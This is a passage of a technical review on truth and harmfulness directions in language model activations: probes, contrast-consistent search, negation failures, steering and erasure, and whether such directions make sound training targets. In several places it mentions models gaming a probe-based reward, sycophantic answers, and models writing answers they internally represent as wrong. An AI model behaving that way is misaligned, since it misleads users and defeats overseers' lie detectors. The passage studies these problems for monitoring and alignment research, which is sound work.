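# Truth and harm directions inside language models as targets for training

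## What a truth or harm direction is, and why training might aim at one

Large language models are neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. To make each prediction, they compute long lists of numbers. Simple classifiers applied to these numbers can often detect whether a sentence in the model's input is true, whether the model's answer is a lie, or whether a user's request is harmful. Many of these classifiers only measure how far a list of numbers lies along one line. Researchers call a line that separates true statements from false ones a truth direction, and a line that separates harmful requests from harmless ones a harmfulness direction.

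A text predictor might represent truth internally even though nobody trains it to sort statements into true and false. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that a system can track the truth as a means to some other end. For example, natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people track the truth, at least in some domains. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore take seriously the idea that models represent truth, but leave open that they don't.

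If such directions exist, developers can use them to monitor a model for lies or dangerous requests. They can also use them in training, for instance by rewarding answers that the classifier labels as true. The results of such training depend heavily on what the classifier detects. A direction that separates true from false sentences in one dataset may track truth or only an encyclopedic style, and if it tracks style, the training will teach the model that style.

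### Activations and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \text{(what layer } \ell \text{ computes)}$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation, written $h$. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its main test case. This open model from Meta has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

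In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, but not the reverse. Within a sentence, therefore, only the last token's activation can draw on the whole sentence, and Poulis and colleagues read truth from the activation at the final full stop. For harm, researchers usually read the activation at the last token of the user's instruction. They look for a separate refusal direction, associated with the model's decision to decline, at the last token before the reply begins.

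The layer also matters. Poulis and colleagues trained a classifier at every layer and found that the truth of simple factual statements became readable in the early to middle layers, while the correctness of sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" became readable much later. So "the truth direction" of a model is shorthand for a direction at one layer and one token position, fitted to one set of examples.

### Two ways to find a direction

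Both of the usual methods begin with activations that carry labels, here "true" and "false". The simpler one averages each class and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The score of a new activation is its projection onto $v$, the dot product $v \cdot h$. The other method is logistic regression, which fits a vector $w$ so that the formula

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

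gives high probabilities to the true examples and low ones to the false. Here $\mu$ is the average of all the training activations, and $w$ is the truth direction. Either way the result is a linear probe, a small classifier that sees the activation and nothing else.

Suppose a model's activations had two coordinates, with values (2, 1), (5, 4) and (8, 7) for three true statements and (0, 1), (3, 4) and (6, 7) for three false ones. The class means are (5, 4) and (3, 4), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the first coordinate. Scoring statements by that coordinate gives 2, 5 and 8 for the true ones and 0, 3 and 6 for the false ones, so the two groups overlap.

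Logistic regression does better on these points. The first coordinate is 1 more than the second in every true statement and 1 less in every false one, so fitting drives $w$ towards a multiple of (1, −1). With $w$ = (2, −2) and the overall mean (4, 4), logistic regression gives each true statement a probability of $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ of being true, and each false one 0.12.

In this example, something unrelated to truth, perhaps sentence length, raises both coordinates together. Logistic regression cancels out this effect, unlike the difference of means. But the same flexibility lets logistic regression rely on any accidental pattern that separates the training examples. If every true sentence in the dataset ended in a country's name, a probe could learn to detect country names instead of truth.

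### Measuring how well a probe works

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn scores into verdicts. If the difference-of-means probe above labels a statement true when the statement's first coordinate exceeds 4, it flags two of the three truths (a true positive rate of 2/3) and one of the three falsehoods (a false positive rate of 1/3). Lowering the threshold to 1 catches all the truths but flags two of the falsehoods.

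Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases. At the threshold of 4, it is 2/3. It is useful when one class is much more common than the other, because ordinary accuracy can then be misleading. If 10 answers in 100 are lies, a lie detector that never goes off is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing.

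AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so it needs no threshold. The toy example has nine pairs of one truth and one falsehood. Ranking by the first coordinate orders six of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67, while the direction (1, −1) orders all nine correctly, for an AUROC of 1. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means the probe separates the classes well but ranks them in reverse. Poulis and colleagues saw this when they took probes from early layers, trained on plain statements, and tested them on statements containing "not".

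A probe with a high AUROC can still classify badly. Suppose a new set of prompts raises every score on the (1, −1) direction by 3, so that truths score 4 and falsehoods 2. The ranking is still perfect, so the AUROC is still 1. But with the threshold still at 0, the probe classifies everything as true, and its balanced accuracy drops to 0.5. Anyone studying transfer, meaning how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another, has to check whether the ranking, the threshold, or both carried over.

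### Steering and erasure

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activation and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, $h' = h + \alpha v$. In the example, subtracting (1, −1) from the true statement at (5, 4) gives (4, 5), which now scores as false. If the model uses the direction, its behaviour should change to match. Herrmann and Levinstein describe such an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who asked a model whether a statement like "Paris is in France" was true, shifted the activations along a candidate truth direction, and checked the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False".

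Concept erasure removes a direction in place of adding to it. With $u$ as the direction scaled to length 1, the operation is

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

Erasing the difference-of-means direction in the example removes the first coordinate. The second coordinate takes the values 1, 4 and 7 for both truths and falsehoods, so no probe can then tell them apart. Erasing (1, −1), the direction that classified perfectly, leaves some of the information about truth in place. All six points land on the diagonal, with the truths at 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5 and the falsehoods at 0.5, 3.5 and 6.5, and ranking by position on the diagonal still puts the truth above the falsehood in six of the nine pairs. The best direction for reading a concept therefore need not be the best one for removing it, and a model that behaves the same after an erasure may have kept a second copy of the concept.

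### Why a learned concept might make a good target

The case for aiming training at such a direction starts from how people come to value things. People fear death, but they have to learn the concept of death, and the brain stores it in a place that DNA cannot specify in advance. Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, infers that the genome cannot hardwire a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, though it can wire a detector to the retina, whose cells sit in predictable places. If so, most human values must arise indirectly, from fairly simple inborn rewards and a great deal of learning. Turner put the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events at about 3%. Commenters on the essay objected that a crude inborn detector could become attached to a concept while the brain is still learning it, as happens in imprinting,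 or that bodily signals such as hunger already give the genome a way in.

Before training, developers are no better placed than the genome, because nobody can say where a network will store the concept "tree". After training, they can look for it, fit a probe, compute a reward from the probe and continue training the same network. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a related contrast. Evolution adjusts the design of a learner once per generation, and each human brain then makes roughly 1.2 billion updates without further supervision. Pope argues that no sensible developer would train an AI that way, so the gap between human values and reproductive fitness is poor evidence about what AI training will produce.

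Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, takes the idea furthest. His *My AGI safety research* (2025) lists intervening directly on a system's desires as one of two "sketchy" plans for alignment. One version would find the activity that goes with a concept such as human flourishing and make the system value whatever evokes that activity. But searching for what is active when somebody says "human flourishing" may turn up a representation of people saying those words. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic in his review of the wider debate, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025).

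### Direct and indirect targets

A concept is a direct target of training when developers compute the loss, reward or label from a measurement of that concept in the model's activations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses probe scores to reward a model for fixing its own made-up facts. In the simplest version of such training, the reward for an answer is $w \cdot h$, the projection of the answer's activation $h$ onto the concept's direction $w$.

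A concept is an indirect target when developers give ordinary feedback on a model's outputs and hope that this strengthens the concept inside the model. Most post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, works this way. People or other models rate answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely, without using a probe. If an internal truth signal helped produce the good answers, training may give it more influence, and developers may later use a probe to check whether that happened.

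With a direct target, the model can learn to write answers that the probe scores incorrectly. If the probe reads the model being trained, the activations can also drift in ways that raise the score without improving the answers. An indirect target gives the model no probe to exploit, but the feedback doesn't specify which concept training should strengthen.

The usual objection to both is that training strengthens whatever best predicts reward, which may only correlate with the concept. Imagine that raters judge 1,000 answers and approve the ones that look right to them. They judge 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly, because the question is hard or the wrong answer flatters them. A component that tracks truth predicts their approval 900 times, while one that tracks what looks right to them predicts it every time. With enough data, those 100 errors lead training to strengthen the second component.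 Anthropic researchers wrote in 2025 that standard feedback might train models to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is wrong.

A probe has the same problem, because somebody labelled its training examples too. Prasad and colleagues note that a flexible reward model can learn many rules that fit a limited set of labels. They expect a small probe on existing features to have fewer wrong rules it could learn, but some remain, as the example of the country names shows.

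John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives the best-known reply, while accepting that any feedback is only a proxy for what people want. A network trained only to predict tends to form compact internal representations of concepts that help it predict. Wentworth's example is the concept of a tree, to which image networks often devote a single neuron or direction. If the network already represents the concept that the feedback is roughly about, using that representation is an easier way to score well than building a detailed model of the raters, so training might settle on it. Wentworth was writing about human values as a whole, and gave a probability of about 70% that predictive training yields a compact representation of them. If it does, Wentworth put the chance that feedback would then lead to an aligned system at only 10–20%. The feedback has to be good enough to pick out the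 concept but too poor to reveal how people produced the feedback, and Wentworth allows that there may be no feedback that meets both conditions.

Some evidence supports the claim that the concepts are already in the model. Anthropic fine-tuned a base version of Haiku 3.5, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, using only labels that the model generated itself. The resulting assistant outperformed one that Anthropic had trained similarly with human supervision. The base model evidently had much of the concept of "a helpful answer" before any human feedback. The result doesn't show which internal representation the fine-tuning strengthened.

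Whether the reply works seems to depend on the kind of mistakes in the feedback. If the 100 bad ratings fall at random, no rival concept predicts them, and truth remains the best simple predictor of approval. If they follow a pattern, some rival concept does predict them, and it may be just as easy to strengthen. A model that has read most of the internet has learned what is true about many things, but also what people believe about them, what they say and what they like to hear. The model's existing concept of truth therefore has an advantage only over correlates that the model has not already learned.

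### Four tests for a target

Experiments can show whether a particular direction would make a good training target, which the arguments so far cannot. To be a safe target, a direction would have to pass four tests.

1. It reads correctly across settings. A probe fitted on one topic, format or type of lie still works on others.
2. It beats surface cues. The probe does better than a classifier that sees only wording, length or format, and it holds up on examples where the cue and the concept point different ways.
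3. The model uses it. Steering along the direction, or erasing it, changes behaviour in the way the concept would predict.
4. It still tracks the concept after training pressure. Once training has pushed on the reading, high scores still go with answers that really are true, or requests that really are harmful.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They treat all four as matters of degree, which is sensible here too, since no direction is likely to pass every test completely. Their standards overlap with the tests above, but they want to know when it is helpful to say that a model believes something, whereas a developer choosing a training target wants to know what training on it will do.

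Reading correctly across settings combines two of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, accuracy and uniformity. Accuracy means that the probe gets the right answer on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, which in practice limits testing to settled facts and excludes sentences like "humans have free will". Uniformity means that one method of decoding works for every subject. If truth lay along the same line for cities and for arithmetic but pointed in opposite directions, they would count that as two different decodings, and so as a failure. They admit that this demand is partly practical, since a model might track truth with a separate signal for each subject, and it would then in a sense have beliefs but no single representation of them. The practical reason is the one that matters for training, because a reward computed from the signal for one subject would teach the model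 nothing reliable about the others.

Checking a probe for coherence partly guards against surface cues. A coherent probe gives the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite readings for a statement and its negation. It should also handle compound sentences built from simpler ones. A probe that responds to wording will usually fail at least one of these tests. The tests also don't require knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent probe should not rate both "even" and "odd" as likely.

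But some correlates of truth easily pass the consistency test. "Most Westerners believe this" is nearly as consistent as truth. Testing accuracy does not rule out these correlates either, because test sets need settled facts, and on settled facts truth coincides with what the scientific community accepts and what anyone can verify online. Ruling them out requires examples where truth and the correlate differ, such as popular misconceptions, or a comparison with a classifier given only the text. Herrmann and Levinstein identify the problem clearly but do not include such a comparison in their standards.

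There is little disagreement about use. Their illustration is a model that recommends an umbrella to someone about to go out in the rain, who could also take a newspaper or an apple. If the model relies on the truth direction, pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false should make it recommend the newspaper instead. It is harder to know which change to expect in general, because an honest model and a deceitful one both need to keep track of the truth but use it differently. A truth direction could therefore pass the test of use in a model that lies fluently, and strengthening the direction would not by itself make that model honest.

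None of the four standards covers training pressure. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss whether beliefs should stay stable over time, but decline to set a requirement for a model whose weights are changing, partly because most people only use models with fixed weights. That is reasonable for measuring belief, but a developer who rewards a model through a probe is deliberately changing the weights, in whatever way raises the score. The probe's accuracy before training is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy afterwards. To measure the later accuracy, someone has to collect new answers from the trained model, establish independently which are true, and run the old probe on them.

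## Simple factual statements and the problem of negation

The search for a truth direction began with yes-no questions and short factual sentences, such as "Cats are mammals" or "Paris is in France". People can label such sentences with confidence, and a large language model's training text will have contained most of the facts. If truth has no single direction even here, it is unlikely to have one for harder questions. The first probes did well on these sentences but poorly when the word "not" was added.

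### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used no human labels because they wanted to avoid passing on human errors. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies only on the fact that a statement and its opposite can't both be true.

CCS takes a question and writes both answers after it, giving "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). The model reads each version, and a linear probe turns the two activations into probabilities. Before that step, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, does the same for "No", and rescales both, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Training then looks for the probe with the smallest loss, summed over all questions:

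$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The minimum is small only when one of them is close to 0, so it penalizes a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Such a probe has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. The formula does not use any information about which answers are right.

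Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, CCS was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues prompted the models to give wrong answers. A model could apparently represent the right answer while writing a different one, and an internal training target would be most useful when this happens.

However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss without tracking knowledge. Suppose a property $h$ equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ has zero loss, because its two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable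 to express most of them, and training may not find them.

Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, about the sentiment of movie reviews, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS had recovered the sentiment well without these words, but its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when they were added. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

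Opinions are a more realistic distraction than random words like "banana", because real datasets contain them. In another experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everybody copies, and gave her a random opinion of each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model showed the same effect clearly only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. In a separate task, sorting articles by topic, the prompt described Alice's views only once and in general terms, but almost half the probes still predicted her opinion on the articles about companies.

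Plots of the model's activations still showed the reviews grouped by sentiment, though less prominently than by Alice's opinion. CCS had no way to select the less prominent grouping, and its predictions were close to those of principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most. Burns and colleagues had hoped to avoid the errors of human raters, but a reward computed from one of these probes would reintroduce those errors whenever a prompt contained somebody's opinion.

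### Labelled probes meet the word "not"

Training on labels avoids the banana problem, because a random word can't predict the labels. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on activations from labelled statements. They used OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, and 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. To check that the classifier worked on new subjects, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, where it did well.

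Other researchers were already using such directions to change what models write. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used questions with labelled answers to find the attention heads (the units that copy information between tokens) whose activity correlated with truthful answers. They then shifted activations along the truthful directions while three open models, LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, were answering. This steering leaves the weights unchanged, but it assumes, as training on the direction would, that moving along the direction makes answers more truthful.

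Levinstein and Herrmann, whose standards for belief appeared in the previous section, found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that the probes failed to generalize to negated sentences. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers. After training on affirmative sentences about other subjects, the classifier correctly labelled 81–83% of statements about scientific facts. When they negated the test sentences, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%. On claims about companies, it fell from 72–77% to 43–56%.

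The probe's 37% accuracy was well below chance, which means it often labeled true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated sentences about companies to the training set, along with the affirmative versions of the test sentences, but accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probe had found a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in sentences that differ even slightly from them.

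CCS did no better on sentences paired with their negations. Its accuracy was 50–57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score, since the evaluator may swap "true" and "false" when that raises the score. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect "not", which satisfies the loss as well as detecting truth does. CCS had also been weak on the kind of model that now dominates, which processes text strictly from left to right. Burns and colleagues had tested one such model, GPT-J, and CCS reached 62% on it, against 85% on the best of the others.

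### Matched datasets and a causal test

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with cleaner data. Each of their main datasets followed one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", and had a negated counterpart. For number comparisons, the counterpart of "x is larger than y" was "x is smaller than y".

The negated datasets help rule out the possibility that a probe is detecting how probable a statement is rather than whether it is true. Language models predict probable text, and true text is usually more probable than false text. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's log probability and its truth was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations. For the negated sets, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still rates "France" as the most likely country after "The city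 of Paris is not in". A probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements must therefore be detecting something other than probability.

To decide where to probe, they had the model judge "The city of Chicago is in Canada", replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and checked whether the verdict moved towards "TRUE". It did when they replaced activations at the city's name, the end of the statement, or the last token before the verdict. They probed the end of the statement, usually at the full stop.

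In the versions of LLaMA-2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison correctly labelled more than 95% of the Spanish translations. This is strong evidence for a general signal, because the two subjects share almost no vocabulary. Probes trained on only one member of a pair transferred less well. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets, especially those where probability and truth diverge.

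Marks and Tegmark then steered the model while it judged translations. They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In the 13B model, a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for changing false to true and 0.97 for the reverse. A logistic regression direction from the same data classified statements about as well but scored only 0.33 and 0.52.

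But the direction for likely text, which is a poor truth probe, also scored 0.70 and 0.54. The steered translations were all affirmative, and truth and probability nearly coincide for those. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses some information along these directions, but not that this information is about truth.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one reason a text predictor might learn a truth signal. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that tracks whether the text so far is accurate can better predict what follows. They trained a one-layer toy model on data with this property. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, and much later began to separate true from false statements along a line, which lowered its prediction error.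 This mechanism would produce a signal that spans subjects, like the one Marks and Tegmark found. But the signal might equally track whether a text is of a generally accurate kind, which is not quite the same as whether a particular statement is true.

### Two directions in place of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones. They wrote each activation as a sum:

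$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the dataset, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is the statement's polarity, +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$, true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative, but lower if they are negated.

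| Statement | Truth $\tau$ | Polarity $p$ | $\tau p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column suggests that $t_P$ tracks whether a sentence mentions Paris together with France, since the value is +1 whenever it does, with or without "not". Marks and Tegmark had guessed that a feature like this, which they called "close association", was interfering with their probes.

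Now fit a probe to affirmative sentences only. True ones average $\mu + t_G + t_P$ and false ones $\mu - t_G - t_P$, so the difference of means points along $t_G + t_P$. A negated sentence, after subtracting $\mu$, has the activation $\tau(t_G - t_P)$. The probe's score for it is

$$\tau\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \tau\,\big(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\big)$$

The probe classifies negated sentences correctly if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$. If $t_P is longer, it labels true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. If the two vectors are equally long, it can't separate true negated sentences from false ones.

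Poulis and colleagues measured what share of the truth-related variation in activations lies along each direction, for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the directions are perpendicular, these shares can stand in for the squared lengths in the formula. At layer 7 the shares are about 0.10 for $t_G$ and 0.38 for $t_P$, so an affirmative sentence scores $0.48\tau$, which has the right sign, and a negated one scores $-0.28\tau$, which has the wrong sign. At layer 12 both shares are about 0.33, so affirmative sentences score $0.66\tau$ and negated ones score 0, no better than chance. By layer 16, $t_G$ has the larger share and the share for $t_P$ is shrinking, so the score for negated sentences has the right sign.

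Actual probes followed this pattern. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city statements, and these were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4. On negated statements, their readings were reversed from layer 4 to layer 10 and recovered in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark had found the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for cities and negated cities started out opposed, became perpendicular and finally lined up. A reward computed from the layer-7 probe would therefore train the model to write false statements such as "Paris is not in France".

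The remedy is to train on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. The polarities then average to zero, so $t_P$ drops out of the difference of means and $t_G$ remains. Bürger and colleagues did this at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using sentences on six topics. Their classifier was 94% accurate on a topic left out of training. Ordinary logistic regression did equally well on the same balanced data, so the balance matters more than the method when sentences have a familiar form. On short role-played lies, such as an estate agent's denial of a termite problem, their classifier was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression. On sentences joined by "and" or "or", which neither classifier had seen in training, theirs was only 75% accurate and logistic regression 70%.

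The formula may also explain the disappointing result of Levinstein and Herrmann's extra data. They added 550 negated sentences to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, which leaves the average polarity at 0.93. A difference-of-means probe would then learn $t_G + 0.93\,t_P$, almost the same direction as before. Their classifier was a multilayer neural network, so this is only a rough guide. The reversed readings they saw in the last layers of their model are harder to explain, because the results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that $t_P$ should have faded there. The older model or the more flexible classifier may be responsible.

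The number of directions a model needs to represent truth depends on the layer. Bürger and colleagues found two, and found no important third when they added sentences joined by "and" or "or". Poulis and colleagues argue that layer 12 is a transitional stage and that later layers rely mainly on $t_G$. That favours a unified concept of truth, at least for city facts. But when Bürger and colleagues erased both directions, a probe could still separate true from false city statements using features specific to that subject. A reward based on one subject could therefore strengthen that subject's specific features along with the general truth signal.

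### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Most of the evidence so far concerns facts that a model can simply recall. Poulis and colleagues also studied cases where the model has to work something out. They built nine tasks and probed every layer of four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemma family.

| Task | Form of the statement |
|---|---|
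| F0 | A city is in a country |
| F1 | A city is not in a country |
| F2 | Two F0 statements joined by "both … and" |
| F3 | A given number of two listed cities are in a country |
| F4 | The same, with five listed cities |
| F5 | Given numbers of six listed cities are in each of two countries |
| A1 | One operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations, such as (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

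Truth became readable early for F0 to F3, but for F4 and F5 it became readable about as late as for arithmetic. F3 looks like counting but behaves like recall, because with only two cities the model can check each one separately, as in F2. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list to three cities, probe performance dropped, and adding a fourth or fifth made little further difference.

At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain city statements transferred well to F1, F2 and F3, but poorly to F4 and F5. Training on F3 didn't help, since that probe reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4. A probe trained on F4 reached 0.82, so the activations contained usable information about the answer in a direction that the F3 probe missed. In arithmetic, probes trained on single operations likewise lost much of their accuracy on two operations and even more on three, and a probe trained on two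 operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

However, the probe trained on single-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2. Statements about sums and statements about cities have little in common except that some of them are correct, so this is some of the best evidence in the study for a shared signal.

The failures on harder tasks are difficult to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the questions. If a model can't compute (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) internally, it may not represent whether a statement about the result is true, which leaves the probe nothing to detect. The harder statements are also longer, and larger models may be able to count and calculate further before the signal disappears. The cause may matter little for training, though, because a reward from a probe fitted to city facts would carry almost no information about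 whether these models had counted correctly.

Instructions also affect the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". For city facts, the truth directions in the two settings were almost perpendicular, and probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy in some layers when the question was present. Different wordings of the question gave nearly the same direction. Adding the question also improved transfer from arithmetic to city facts, from 0.96 to 1.0 for single operations and from weak to 0.96 for double operations.

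As a control, a meaningless sentence of the same length shifted the directions less and did not improve transfer. Removing "Answer" but keeping the question made the direction resemble the one for bare statements again. The shift therefore seems to need both a question and a place to answer it, and the probe may then be detecting the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to write. That would explain the better transfer, since every task ends in one of the same two words. The benefit also varied by model family. In the Gemma models, it appeared mainly in transfer from counting to simple facts.

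### How much the wording gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well wording alone predicts truth in Marks and Tegmark's datasets by training classifiers on short runs of letters and words, without a language model. The classifiers did no better than chance on city statements. They were right 99% of the time on "larger than" statements, because a statement that begins with a big number is usually true. High accuracy within the "larger than" dataset is therefore no evidence that a model represents truth.

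Transfer is a better test because the useful words differ between datasets. Garg trained the wording classifiers on one set of statements, tested them on another, and compared them with Marks and Tegmark's published difference-of-means probes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than + smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
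| Cities + negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The top two rows support the general truth direction about as strongly as accuracy scores can, because the probes are nearly perfect even though wording doesn't help predict the labels. In the third row, the 70B probe does no better than a classifier that has memorised which cities and countries appear together in true sentences, and so misclassifies sentences when "not" reverses their labels. The account by Bürger and colleagues explains this failure if $t_P$ was slightly longer than $t_G$ at that layer.

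That explanation doesn't cover the last row. Bürger and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, true and false number comparisons separate only along $t_G$, with no polarity component, so a probe trained on "larger than" should work on "smaller than". In LLaMA-2-13B, such a probe is wrong 93% of the time, almost as consistently as the wording classifier, and in the 70B model it is close to guessing. These are different models, so the findings don't strictly conflict, but neither type of comparison contains a "not" that could explain the reversal.

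One could extend the formula by setting $p$ to +1 for "larger" and −1 for "smaller", with a second direction that tracks whether the first number is bigger. That would explain why training on both kinds of comparison gives a probe that transfers to Spanish. But each pair of opposites might then need its own second direction, and a developer can only balance the training data for pairs somebody has thought of. A pair left unbalanced, such as "before" and "after" or "causes" and "prevents", could reverse a reward just as "not" did.

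## Five kinds of truth, and lies told to please the user

Most of the directions so far came from short sentences about cities, numbers and translations. A developer who wants to reward truthful answers needs a signal that also works for science, logic and ethics, and for sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Researchers had reached opposite conclusions about whether models have such a signal. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides were partly right. They propose that a model has some directions that track truth in every domain, some in several, and some in only one.

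### Earlier results on transfer between tasks

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were right, using ten datasets that ranged from trivia to mathematics and film reviews. They read the activation at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one Mistral model, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics. Probes tested on a dataset they weren't trained on rarely beat a simpler detector that used only the probabilities of the model's output words, although they had seemed to transfer before that comparison. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts, so Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several "skill-specific" signals.

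*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found much the same on seven datasets. Probes trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh. A single probe trained on all seven did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes.

Liu, Chen and colleagues were more optimistic in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). A probe they trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on that dataset and 54% accurate elsewhere. But when they trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, accuracy reached about 70% on three kinds of task they had left out. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples. However, OpenAI's models wrote many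 of the wrong answers, so the probe may have learned something about their style.

Part of the disagreement may come from whose answers the researchers labelled. Orgad and Azizian and their colleagues used the model's own answers, while Liu and colleagues used prepared ones. Poulis and colleagues treat the two cases as separate questions. A model that writes a wrong answer often has no better one available, so a probe can detect only signs of uncertainty, which could easily differ between recalling a date and solving an equation. Poor transfer of such probes between tasks is therefore weak evidence about how models represent truth when they do have the right answer.

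### Five types of truth and two sets of lies

Ying and colleagues built datasets for five types of truth:

| Type | Example of a true statement or honest act |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
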